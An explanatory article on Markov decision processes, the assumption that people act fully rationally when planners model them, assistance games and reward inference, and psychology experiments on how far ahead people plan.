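# The assumption of full rationality in Markov decision process planning with people

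## What does a Markov decision process maximise, and what is a fully rational actor?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model for making a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It grew out of operations research in the 1950s and is now used by ecologists, economists, hospital planners and telecommunications engineers. It is also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives. Solving an MDP means finding the way of acting that earns the most reward, on average, over the whole series of choices.

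Many programs that solve MDPs deal with people. They recommend treatments to a doctor, share a task with a worker, or observe someone's choices to work out what that person wants. Such a program has to predict what people will do, and a common assumption is that they will always choose the best possible action. How reasonable this is depends on what "best possible" means in the model and what it would take for a person to achieve it every time.

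### The parts of the model

An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a set of actions. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who observes a patient's condition in each period and picks a treatment, such as intravenous fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for a patient with sepsis. The patient's condition is the state and the treatment is the action. When the doctor takes action a in state s, the patient moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). Each move has a reward r(s, a, s′), a number that is positive for good results and negative for bad ones.

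"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whoever defines the states must therefore include any history that affects what happens next. If a patient's response to a drug depends on whether she has had it before, for example, the state has to include her drug history.

A policy, written π, is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their sum, with each later reward multiplied by a further discount factor γ:

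G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% of the same reward now. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. For a task that is sure to end, γ can be 1, and the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

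The same policy can bring a high return on one occasion and a low one on the next, because outcomes depend partly on chance. The value function Vπ(s) therefore gives the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes when the process starts in state s and the actor follows π from then on. An MDP maximises this expected return. The next reward is only one part of it, so a treatment that makes the patient worse today can be optimal if it leads to enough good days later.

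### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Comparing policies one by one is hopeless. With 100 states and two actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning an action to each state, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. The mathematician Richard Bellman found a way round this in the 1950s, by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can come after it. Write V∗(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can obtain from s. Then the Bellman optimality equation is

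V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) )

The value of a state is the value of the best action there. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states it might lead to. Suppose a treatment has side effects that count as −1, and leads with probability 0.8 to a state worth 10 and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the treatment is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. If waiting has no side effects but leads to the good state only half the time, it is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The doctor should treat, and the patient's present state is worth 6.2.

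There is one such equation for every state. For a finite MDP with γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies them all, and a policy that takes an action attaining the maximum in each state is optimal. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recall the standard result that there is always an optimal policy that is stationary (the same rule at every date) and deterministic (no randomising).

A similar equation gives the value of any particular policy, but it replaces the maximum with an average that weights each action by the probability the policy assigns to it. In the optimality equation, V∗(s′) on the right-hand side is itself a maximum, and so are the later values used to calculate it. The value it gives an action now is therefore correct only if somebody takes the best action at every later state that might come up.

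Value iteration turns the equation into a procedure:

1. Give every state a starting estimate V₀(s), usually 0.
2. For each action in each state, work out the expected reward plus γ times the current estimate for the next state.
3. Make the largest of these numbers the new estimate for that state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all the states until no estimate changes by more than some small threshold.
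5. In each state, choose the action with the largest number.

If the estimates start at zero, the first sweep computes the best return obtainable in one step, the second computes the best return obtainable in two steps, and so on. Each sweep also shrinks the largest error in the estimates to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps reduce it to less than a tenth of its original size.

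The work grows only moderately with the number of states and actions, far more slowly than the work of comparing policies. But the number of states can itself be very large. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to produce about a billion states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, so a computer that updated a billion positions a second would need about three thousand years for a single sweep. Planners rely on approximations for problems of that size.

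### A small tree, solved backwards

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) uses an MDP small enough to solve by hand. Its outcomes are not random, and γ can be 1 because the task ends after at most two steps. The actor first chooses Left or Right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right gives no reward and leads to a second choice, where Left ends the task with a reward of −1 and Right with a reward of +1.

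We solve this backwards, starting with the later choice. Right gives +1 there and Left gives −1, so the value of reaching that choice is the larger reward, 1. At the start, Left is worth 0.5. Right is worth 0 now plus 1 from the later choice, for a total of 1. The optimal policy is to choose Right both times, and the value of the start is 1.

Value iteration reaches this result in two sweeps. After the first sweep, the later choice has its correct value of 1, but the start has a value of only 0.5 because the sweep compared Left with Right using the old estimate of 0 for the later choice. An actor who stopped calculating at that point would go Left. The second sweep uses the updated value of 1, which makes the value of Right higher than that of Left.

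Going Right at the start earns nothing in itself. It is worth 1 only because the calculation assumes that the later choice will also be Right, which is the best action there. If whoever makes the later choice flips a coin instead, the average result is 0, and Left is the better start. A planner that knew about the coin would recommend Left and would still be maximising expected return. So a planner can be fully rational without assuming that anyone else is. It treats a person as fully rational when it takes the maximum at a choice that belongs to that person.

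### What full rationality requires

The ideal of full rationality is much older than its use in planning software. The economist and computing pioneer Herbert Simon described it in order to criticise it in *A Behavioural Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The "economic man" of traditional theory, he wrote, knows the relevant facts about his surroundings, has stable and well-organised preferences, and can calculate which available course of action best satisfies them. An actor making a sequence of choices also needs a fixed way of weighing later rewards against earlier ones. A fully rational actor in an MDP therefore has consistent preferences, correct beliefs, a constant discount factor, and enough computing power to find the maximum. People fall short of each requirement, but the requirements are separate, so an actor can meet some and fail others.

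Consistent preferences have an exact definition, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, that is, options that bring various outcomes with stated probabilities. There are four axioms, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain them with an apple, a banana and a piece of chocolate:

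- Completeness: for any two options, the actor prefers one or is indifferent between them; "I cannot compare these" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: an actor who likes the apple at least as much as the banana, and the banana at least as much as the chocolate, likes the apple at least as much as the chocolate.
- Independence: an actor who prefers the apple to the banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between banana and chocolate, whatever the weight of the coin.
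- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some mixture of apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a number for each outcome, such that the actor always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The numbers come from continuity, which guarantees that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good to the actor as the middle one. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and the actor is indifferent between a sure banana and a 70% chance of the apple with a 30% chance of the chocolate, then the banana has a utility of 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but once they are chosen, the actor's preferences determine every other utility.

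The theorem doesn't require the actor to have these numbers in mind. The utility function summarises preferences the actor already has. This is why many researchers expect any sufficiently coherent agent to behave as though it were maximising something. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, cites such "coherence theorems" as one answer to why agents should maximise expected utility.

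The axioms are disputed, even as a definition of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of reason, and a line of work going back to Robert Aumann in 1962 does without it. An actor who gives up continuity can rank one good above any amount of another, such as safety above speed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) builds a theory of MDPs for these lexicographic rankings, while presenting the original theorem as the formal basis for maximising expected utility. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which covers rivals to expected utility, lists four standing challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods with no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Expected utility is still the prevailing theory, and MDPs rest on it.

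Consistent preferences do not guarantee correct beliefs. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting, the probabilities are given with the options, as in roulette. Philosophers and economists often read the probabilities in expected utility theory as a person's own degrees of belief, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, points out that the formalism does not require this reading. Under this reading, someone can satisfy every axiom and still be badly wrong about the world. For example, a person in the small tree might mix up the two endings of the later choice. She calculates that Right is worth 1 at the start, goes Right, then goes Left, certain of getting +1. She gets −1 even though her preferences are consistent and her arithmetic is correct. To be fully rational in an MDP, an actor must also use probabilities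 that match the transition probabilities P.

With a constant discount factor, an actor never wants to abandon a plan merely because the date has come closer. Suppose γ is 0.9 per day, and the choice is between a reward of 100 on one day and 110 on the next. On the earlier day, the 110 is worth 0.9 × 110 = 99, so the actor takes the 100. A month earlier, both values are smaller by the same factor, so the actor still prefers the 100. Working backwards depends on this consistency, because the value the calculation assigns to a later state must be the value the actor will use to choose on getting there.

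The remaining assumption is unlimited computation. Most formal theories of choice assume that the actor knows everything that follows logically from what she already knows. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how odd this is with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The amount of computation can grow quickly in a sequential problem, since forty choices between two actions make more than a trillion possible sequences. *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback of the classical picture. Planning software has limited computation too, as the backgammon figures show, so it may well model a person as reaching an optimum that the software could not compute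 itself.

### From expected utility to expected return

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers single choices between lotteries, but an MDP involves many choices and a reward at every step. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out this difference, which raises the question of whether maximising expected return is the same as maximising expected utility.

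This is true on one further condition. Bowling and colleagues start by treating a whole history, everything that happens from the first step to the last, as the outcome over which the actor has preferences. If those preferences satisfy the four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). One could then define the reward of each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward would depend on everything before it, whereas an MDP's reward depends only on the latest step.

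To close the gap they add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories A and B, and put the same first step t in front of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to change by a factor γ(t) that depends on the step t and on nothing else:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × ( u(A) − u(B) )

Suppose a coin flip will decide which of two histories the actor lives through, and one of the two must begin with an extra step. When γ(t) is 1, the actor does not mind which history gets the delay, even if she much prefers one to the other.

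Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history is the reward of its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this formula repeatedly with a constant discount factor γ gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the return. For an actor who meets these conditions, the expected return of a policy is therefore its expected utility, and solving the Bellman equation gives the policy she would rank highest.

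Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a similar result in a different way. They started from memoryless preferences, meaning that the past does not affect how the actor ranks possible futures. This assumption alone yields a reward for each step and a multiplier on the future return. Getting the plain sum of rewards that many MDPs use requires a stronger condition.

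In both results the multiplier may differ from step to step, so the single constant γ of the usual MDP is an extra restriction that rationality does not require. Bowling and colleagues cite earlier work by Silviu Pitis for the claim that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that one might reasonably call rational. Plans can also be stable without a constant γ, because stability requires the same recursive form at every step, and a discount that varies from step to step still has that form.

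The converse also holds. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) cites the result that every MDP reward function corresponds to preferences that satisfy all the axioms, including the extra one. Anyone who writes a reward function for a planner therefore commits to these axioms, perhaps without noticing.

Some ordinary preferences break the fifth axiom. Suppose someone has the same two options in each of two rooms and wants to take a different one in each, without caring which comes first. No reward that depends only on the current room and action can express this preference, because what is good in the second room depends on what happened in the first. Bowling and colleagues analyse an example of this form, which comes from earlier work by David Abel and colleagues. A strong dislike of variation causes a similar problem. Suppose an actor receives a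 reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If she cares enough about a predictable total, she will choose the opposite of what she received, so that the sum is always 1. In both cases, the solution is to enlarge the state so that it records what has already happened.

A fully rational actor can still be cautious about money. Someone who prefers a certain €45 to an even chance of €100 or nothing may assign utilities of 0 to nothing, 0.6 to €45 and 1 to €100. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for the certain €45. Reward in an MDP measures preference, and it need not rise in proportion to euros, minutes or anything else an outsider can count.

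### A standard for decisions and a prediction of behaviour

Everything so far defines what it means to choose well. Whether anybody chooses that way is a separate question, and the same mathematics can be used to answer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of theory. A normative theory sets the standard for judging a decision, a descriptive theory explains or predicts what people in fact decide, and a prescriptive theory recommends what particular people, with the abilities they have, ought to do. It illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct addition, but they don't describe how a child adds, and they would be a poor way to teach a class to add.

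In the small tree, "Right and then Right is the best plan" is a normative statement, and it is true whoever is playing. "This person will go Right at the later choice" is a prediction, which only evidence about the person can support. "This person should go Left at the start" is a prescription, which may be sound if the prediction is wrong.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish having a goal from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. A chess player who blunders, for example, still wanted to win. They use this distinction to answer a common objection to the von Neumann–Morgenstern model, that it does not apply to human beings because decades of experiments, including those of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, found people departing from it. The reply is a good one, but it defends the model only as a standard. If behaviour can stray that far from the goal, a planner that knows a person's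 goal perfectly still does not know what the person will do next.

Simon wrote that developments in the theory of the firm had raised great doubts about economic man, both as an account of how firms do behave and as an account of how they "should". He proposed replacing it with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have, which he named bounded rationality in 1957. A boundedly rational actor sets a level that would be good enough and stops at an option that reaches it, instead of searching for the maximum. Simon called this satisficing. In the small tree, someone who would be content with 0.4 looks at Left, sees 0.5, takes it, and never finds out what lies to the right. By the standard of the MDP she has lost half a point, but it is hard to call her choice foolish if the time and effort of looking further were worth more to her than that.

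The idea applies to machines as well as people. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) takes it as a foundation for software agents, because an agent generally cannot compute an optimal policy over all possible futures and has to settle for a course of action that looks adequate. Such an agent must also choose how much computation, money and human attention to devote to deciding what to do, a choice the basic MDP does not include.

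## Where does a planner assume that people are rational?

An MDP does not need the people in it to be rational. The planner that knew about the coin in the small tree simply averaged over the later choice, and the same approach works in general. Suppose the machine takes action a, the person takes action h, and the two together lead to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, h). If the planner knows the human policy, πᴴ(h | s), and this policy stays fixed, it can average the person's actions into the transition probabilities:

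P′(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ πᴴ(h | s) × P(s′ | s, a, h)

The planner averages the rewards in the same way. This leaves an ordinary MDP in which only the machine chooses, and value iteration solves it as before. The solution is the machine's best response to the person, which is the policy that yields the most reward given how the person behaves.

Suppose a delivery robot and a nurse reach a hospital doorway together. Getting through is worth 2 and a collision is worth −20. The nurse steps back 70% of the time. Otherwise she walks on, and if the robot is moving too, they collide half the time. Going ahead therefore has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of a collision and an expected value of 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 20 = −1.3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting one step for her to pass is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot should wait. The best joint outcome is for the nurse to step back at once. A planner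 that assumed she would do this would value going ahead at 2 and send the robot through.

After the averaging, the person is part of the environment, or "absorbed in the world", as Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) put it in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*. She can be fallible to any degree. *AvE* (2020), a method for training assistants by reinforcement learning, allows for a person whose policy might never reach her goal, and includes the effects of her actions in the transition function. In *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (2021), the person's choice also depends on what the machine has just done, so πᴴ(h | s, a) replaces πᴴ(h | s).

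Full rationality comes in when a designer puts an ideal actor where πᴴ should be. This commonly happens at four points.

### Expecting people to follow advice

A navigation app works out the fastest route as though the driver will take every turn. But the driver holds the wheel, so the policy that takes effect is a mixture, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet write as

π_eff = α × π_rec + (1 − α) × π_base

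Here π_rec is the recommended policy, π_base is what the person does without advice, and α is the adherence level, the probability that the person takes the recommended action. An app that solves the MDP and recommends the optimal policy implicitly sets α to 1. This assumption is easy to miss because α then drops out of the equations.

Setting α to 1 assumes more than that the driver is rational, since a rational driver would ignore the app if she could see that the road ahead was flooded and the app had no record of it. A driver who intends to obey may also miscount the exits. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2021) studies this second kind of failure, in which a person departs from the policy because she is unsure which state she is in. It points out that an optimal policy executed badly may be much worse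 than a policy that would be suboptimal if followed perfectly but allows for her errors.

### Expecting good choices later on

The Bellman optimality equation scores each action by the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′), where V∗(s′) takes the maximum at every later choice and so assumes that the person will choose optimally. This assumption matters when she takes one piece of advice and then carries on alone, because the value of the advice depends on what she does next. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in chess, where a strong engine ranks moves on the assumption of optimal play afterwards. When the person will finish the game unaided, they replace V∗(s′) with Vᴴ(s′), the expected return if she continues in her own way.

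Suppose a chess engine suggests sacrificing a rook for an attack that forces a win if the player gets the next eight moves exactly right. The engine scores this as a certain win. A club player who finds each move with probability 0.8 will find all eight about 17% of the time. If a quiet alternative gives her an even chance of winning, it is much better advice, even though the engine ranks it lower.

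### Expecting a partner to play the best joint plan

When a person and a machine act side by side, the simplest calculation chooses for both of them:

V(s) = maxₐ maxₕ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, h) × ( r(s, a, h, s′) + γV(s′) )

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes the two players in such a calculation as a single "hive mind". Taking the maximum over h assumes that the person is fully rational. Replacing the maximum with Σₕ πᴴ(h | s) gives back the averaging formula.

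*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. One soup is ready to serve and another pot still needs an onion. The best joint plan is for the person to fetch the onion while the machine serves the soup. But the person is standing near the plates and is evidently about to take one and serve the soup herself. A machine that expects her to follow the best plan and fetch the onion goes for a plate as well, and the pot stays unfilled.

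Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that recomputes the joint plan after every step to account for what the partner just did. It still predicts that her next action will be whatever the new joint plan requires.

### Reading behaviour as the best means to a goal

Planners often have to work out what someone wants from what she does, which is known as reward inference or inverse reinforcement learning. Write θ for her goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal after seeing action h is proportional to its earlier probability times the chance that someone with that goal would do h:

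P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × πᴴ(h | s, θ)

The planner assumes rationality in the last factor, πᴴ. If people always act optimally, πᴴ is zero for every action that is not optimal for θ. Suppose a shopper wants decaffeinated coffee but picks up the ordinary jar beside it by mistake. The planner then assigns "wants decaf" a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it, because each update multiplies by that zero.

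A common weaker assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), so worse mistakes are rarer. If the right jar is worth 1 more than the wrong one and β = 2, she picks the wrong jar about 12% of the time. If the planner starts at even odds that she wants decaf and then sees her pick the other jar, the probability that she wants decaf falls to about 12%, and later evidence can raise it again. As β grows, this model approaches full rationality.

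### People who remember, learn and adapt

The averaging formula needs a human policy that depends only on the present state and never changes. Real policies often fail on both counts.

In the most general model in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a person's action can depend on the whole history of the interaction. Someone who saw a robot drop a glass yesterday may not let it carry one today. The planner can add the relevant history to the state, as with the patient's drug history, but Gori and colleagues note that this makes the problem harder to solve. If only the present and previous states matter, 1,000 states become up to a million pairs. A hidden variable that summarises the history, such as the person's current trust in the robot, is more compact, but the machine has to estimate it.

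People also learn, sometimes about their own tastes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a robot that helps someone who is still finding out which options she likes. It reports the surprising result that a person who learns better alone does not necessarily form a better team with the robot.

Adaptation to the machine is the most awkward case, because the machine causes the change. A driver whose car corrects her steering may start paying less attention, and a policy estimated before the car had this feature would then no longer describe her. Gori and colleagues explain that when the user's policy changes, the transition probabilities change too, and learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to find the optimum. It also becomes hard to judge the assistant, since the user may have learned to work around its poor choices. One response is to model the adaptation, as *Planning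 with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) does by assuming that people have bounded memory and adjust to what the robot does.

### Goals the machine cannot see

Averaging fails in a different way when people want different things. Suppose half the guests in a house want coffee and half want tea. The averaged policy gives a 50% chance of coffee on every visit, no matter how many times the same guest has chosen it. The guest's preference is a part of the state that the robot cannot see.

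The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends an MDP with a set of observations and a probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Its policy chooses actions based on the belief.

Suppose 80% of coffee drinkers and 40% of tea drinkers walk first to the left-hand cupboard. When a guest does so, the robot's probability that the guest wants coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, making coffee now is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Asking guarantees the right drink but takes time and annoys the guest. If the penalty for that is 0.2, asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A POMDP planner can therefore have a reason to ask questions,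 while an MDP planner never does because it already knows the state.

This makes planning much harder. Even with two possible goals, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many beliefs to plan for. A POMDP also still needs a human policy. The 80% and 40% above describe how guests behave, and a designer without data may well set these numbers by assuming that each guest acts optimally.

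### Assistance games

A POMDP with a fixed human policy still treats the person as part of the environment, whereas an assistance game treats her as a player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a, h; θ), but only the human knows the parameter θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and learns from what she does. The best pair of policies has the highest expected shared return.

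The difference matters because a person who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes this choice is optimal infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

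Standard reward inference assumes that the person acts optimally, as if no robot were there. The example shows that this assumption can be false even when the person is fully rational.

One of the two ways to solve an assistance game is to fix a human policy and compute the robot's best response. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssistanceZero*, this amounts to solving a POMDP. The human policy can come from records of real behaviour. They used this approach to train an assistant for building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

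The other approach is to look for the best pair of policies, which again assumes full rationality and demands more of the human. She must choose the actions that best combine doing the task with informing the robot, and she must know how the robot will interpret them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the optimal pair represents what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and that a real system would have to deal with coordination problems.

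They also proved that a single planner can find this pair by solving a POMDP whose hidden states combine each state of the world with each possible θ. But this planner has to choose a rule that gives the human's action under every θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. With five actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly ten million. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still regard exact solutions as generally out of reach for a robot that must respond in real time, although they identify a special class of games in which one well-chosen human action is enough to identify the goal.

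### Why designers make the assumption

The most practical reason to assume rationality is a lack of data. A planner can compute an optimal policy from the transition probabilities and rewards without observing anybody. A realistic πᴴ requires records of people, preferably in the situations that the machine will create, and those situations may not exist until somebody has built the machine. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen layout. The models they trained on these games sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, and needed an extra rule to free them.

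The assumption also saves an optimisation, because one calculation for the hive mind produces both the machine's plan and the prediction of the person. Without it, the designer has to model the person first and then compute a best response to that model. If the person also responds to the machine, each policy depends on the other, and Gori and colleagues note that the full two-player problem is often intractable.

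Finally, full rationality is a clear standard, because a fixed MDP has one optimal value but countless ways of falling short of it. In *Incorporating Human Cognitive Limitations Into Sequential Decision Making Problems and Algorithms*, Gopalakrishnan (2022) calls the rational agent the baseline assumption but also criticizes the usual replacements. Boltzmann models treat errors as random, whereas people's errors are often systematic, and a model fitted to records of behaviour may not carry over to new conditions. These are good reasons to be careful about the replacement, but they are not evidence that people act optimally.

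Gori and colleagues defend the assumption on more philosophical grounds, arguing that a designer can always model a user as rational because any observed behaviour is optimal under some reward function. They acknowledge that this may make the assumption unfalsifiable. It can also make the assumption useless to a planner. For example, if a driver misses her exit by mistake, a car that treats her behaviour as optimal could conclude that she wanted to miss it and help her do so again.

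## How do people's step-by-step decisions depart from the ideal?

A planner can allow for drivers who miss their exit only if the misses follow some pattern. Psychologists look for such patterns by giving volunteers a small MDP, recording every choice, and testing which change to the ideal calculation best reproduces those choices. People may look too few steps ahead, weigh outcomes and probabilities oddly, discount the future unevenly, or misjudge which state they are in. Each departure changes a different part of the MDP and leads to different mistakes.

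### How far ahead people look

Planning depth is how many steps ahead a person plans before choosing. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it by comparing the person's choices with those of programs that plan different numbers of steps ahead.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and every move brought a gain or a loss. The volunteers knew how many moves they had, from two to eight, so the longest problems had 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

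The best sequence sometimes required taking the large loss to reach the large gain after it. People were willing to do this when only three moves remained, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. Huys and colleagues suggest that someone who imagines a large loss is likely to stop there and ignore whatever comes after. For example, suppose a person stops with probability 0.6 after a large loss and 0.2 after any other move. A loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70, but on average she values it at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14. A loss of 20 followed by a gain of 20 is worth 0, but she values it at −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4, so she chooses it over the better route.

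A model of complete look-ahead predicted 77% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best model, which predicted 91%, people could stop looking ahead early, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss, and were drawn towards boxes that had paid well in the past. Of the 46 volunteers, 40 were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. This tendency was about as strong in the groups where it cost money as in the group where it was harmless. Ordinary loss aversion does not explain it. Losses weighed about 1.4 times as much as equal gains, but models that included this weighting still fitted better when they also included early stopping.

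Past rewards also led people into a different error. From one box, they could either gain 20, or lose 20 and move to a box that often led to the large gain. When they had only one move left, they had no time to collect that gain, yet they still took the loss about 40% of the time.

If people stop searching early, they still have to put some value on what lies beyond. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that they use habit. A person adds up the rewards of the first k steps and then adds γᵏ times a value remembered from earlier experience:

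Q(s, a) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ × Q_habit

With k = 0 she acts purely from habit, and with a large k she plans everything.

Keramati and colleagues tested this on 30 students, who chose between pictures at two successive stages to reach one of four final pictures, only one of which held a reward. Each choice led to its usual result 70% of the time and to an unusual one otherwise. Suppose someone reaches the reward through a usual first result and an unusual second one. Her next first choice then indicates how far ahead she plans. If she plans both steps, she should switch, because the other picture is now the likelier way back to the reward. If she plans one step and relies on habit for the rest, she should repeat her first choice, because the second stage it led to has just produced a reward.

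Half the students had 2 seconds for each choice and half had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full planning with one-step planning plus habit, and the hurried group relied more on habit. At the second stage, where only one step remained to plan, habit had a weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other. The experiment also shows that the earlier account is incomplete. No reward came before the final stage, so students who stopped planning after one step and counted the rest as zero would have had no reason to prefer either first picture. The students did have preferences, so they must have been assigning some other value to the later steps.

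People's planning also improves with practice. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. Their model scores positions by counting patterns on the board, explores the most promising moves first, and overlooks some patterns at random. They fitted it to 30 people who played over five sessions. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, and playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. In their analysis, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and overlooking fewer patterns for 46. A model that explained human error only by a short planning horizon would therefore miss at least half of the improvement. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth grew by roughly one step per hundred games.

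Estimates of how many steps ahead people plan are less certain than estimates of how that number changes. The best-fitting model looked four to six steps ahead, which is further than players say they look and further than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that their model often keeps searching after its decision is settled, and that adding a rule for stopping sooner lowers the estimated depths.

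Practice may not always deepen planning. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) predicts that people plan less deeply with experience, because their remembered values become more accurate and they gain less from searching further. Both effects could occur, depending on the task. Someone who drives the same route every day can rely on memory, while a board game player keeps facing new positions.

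Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, tested whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Volunteers used a phone to trace a path through all the "gems" on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some of the 90 problems could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem. Others required planning further ahead, by up to eight gems, to avoid a dead end. The study compared each person's path before the first backtrack with the paths of eight planning algorithms, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. At every level of difficulty, people's paths most often matched those of the algorithm that looked only as far ahead as the problem required.

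That is an impressive degree of adjustment, though the setting favoured it. The whole grid was visible, nothing moved, and quick solutions earned more points. The analysis covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 problems, and they may have been unusually willing to plan. Their choices became noisier as the problems required deeper planning. The study does not establish how people judge, before finding a solution, how deeply they need to plan.

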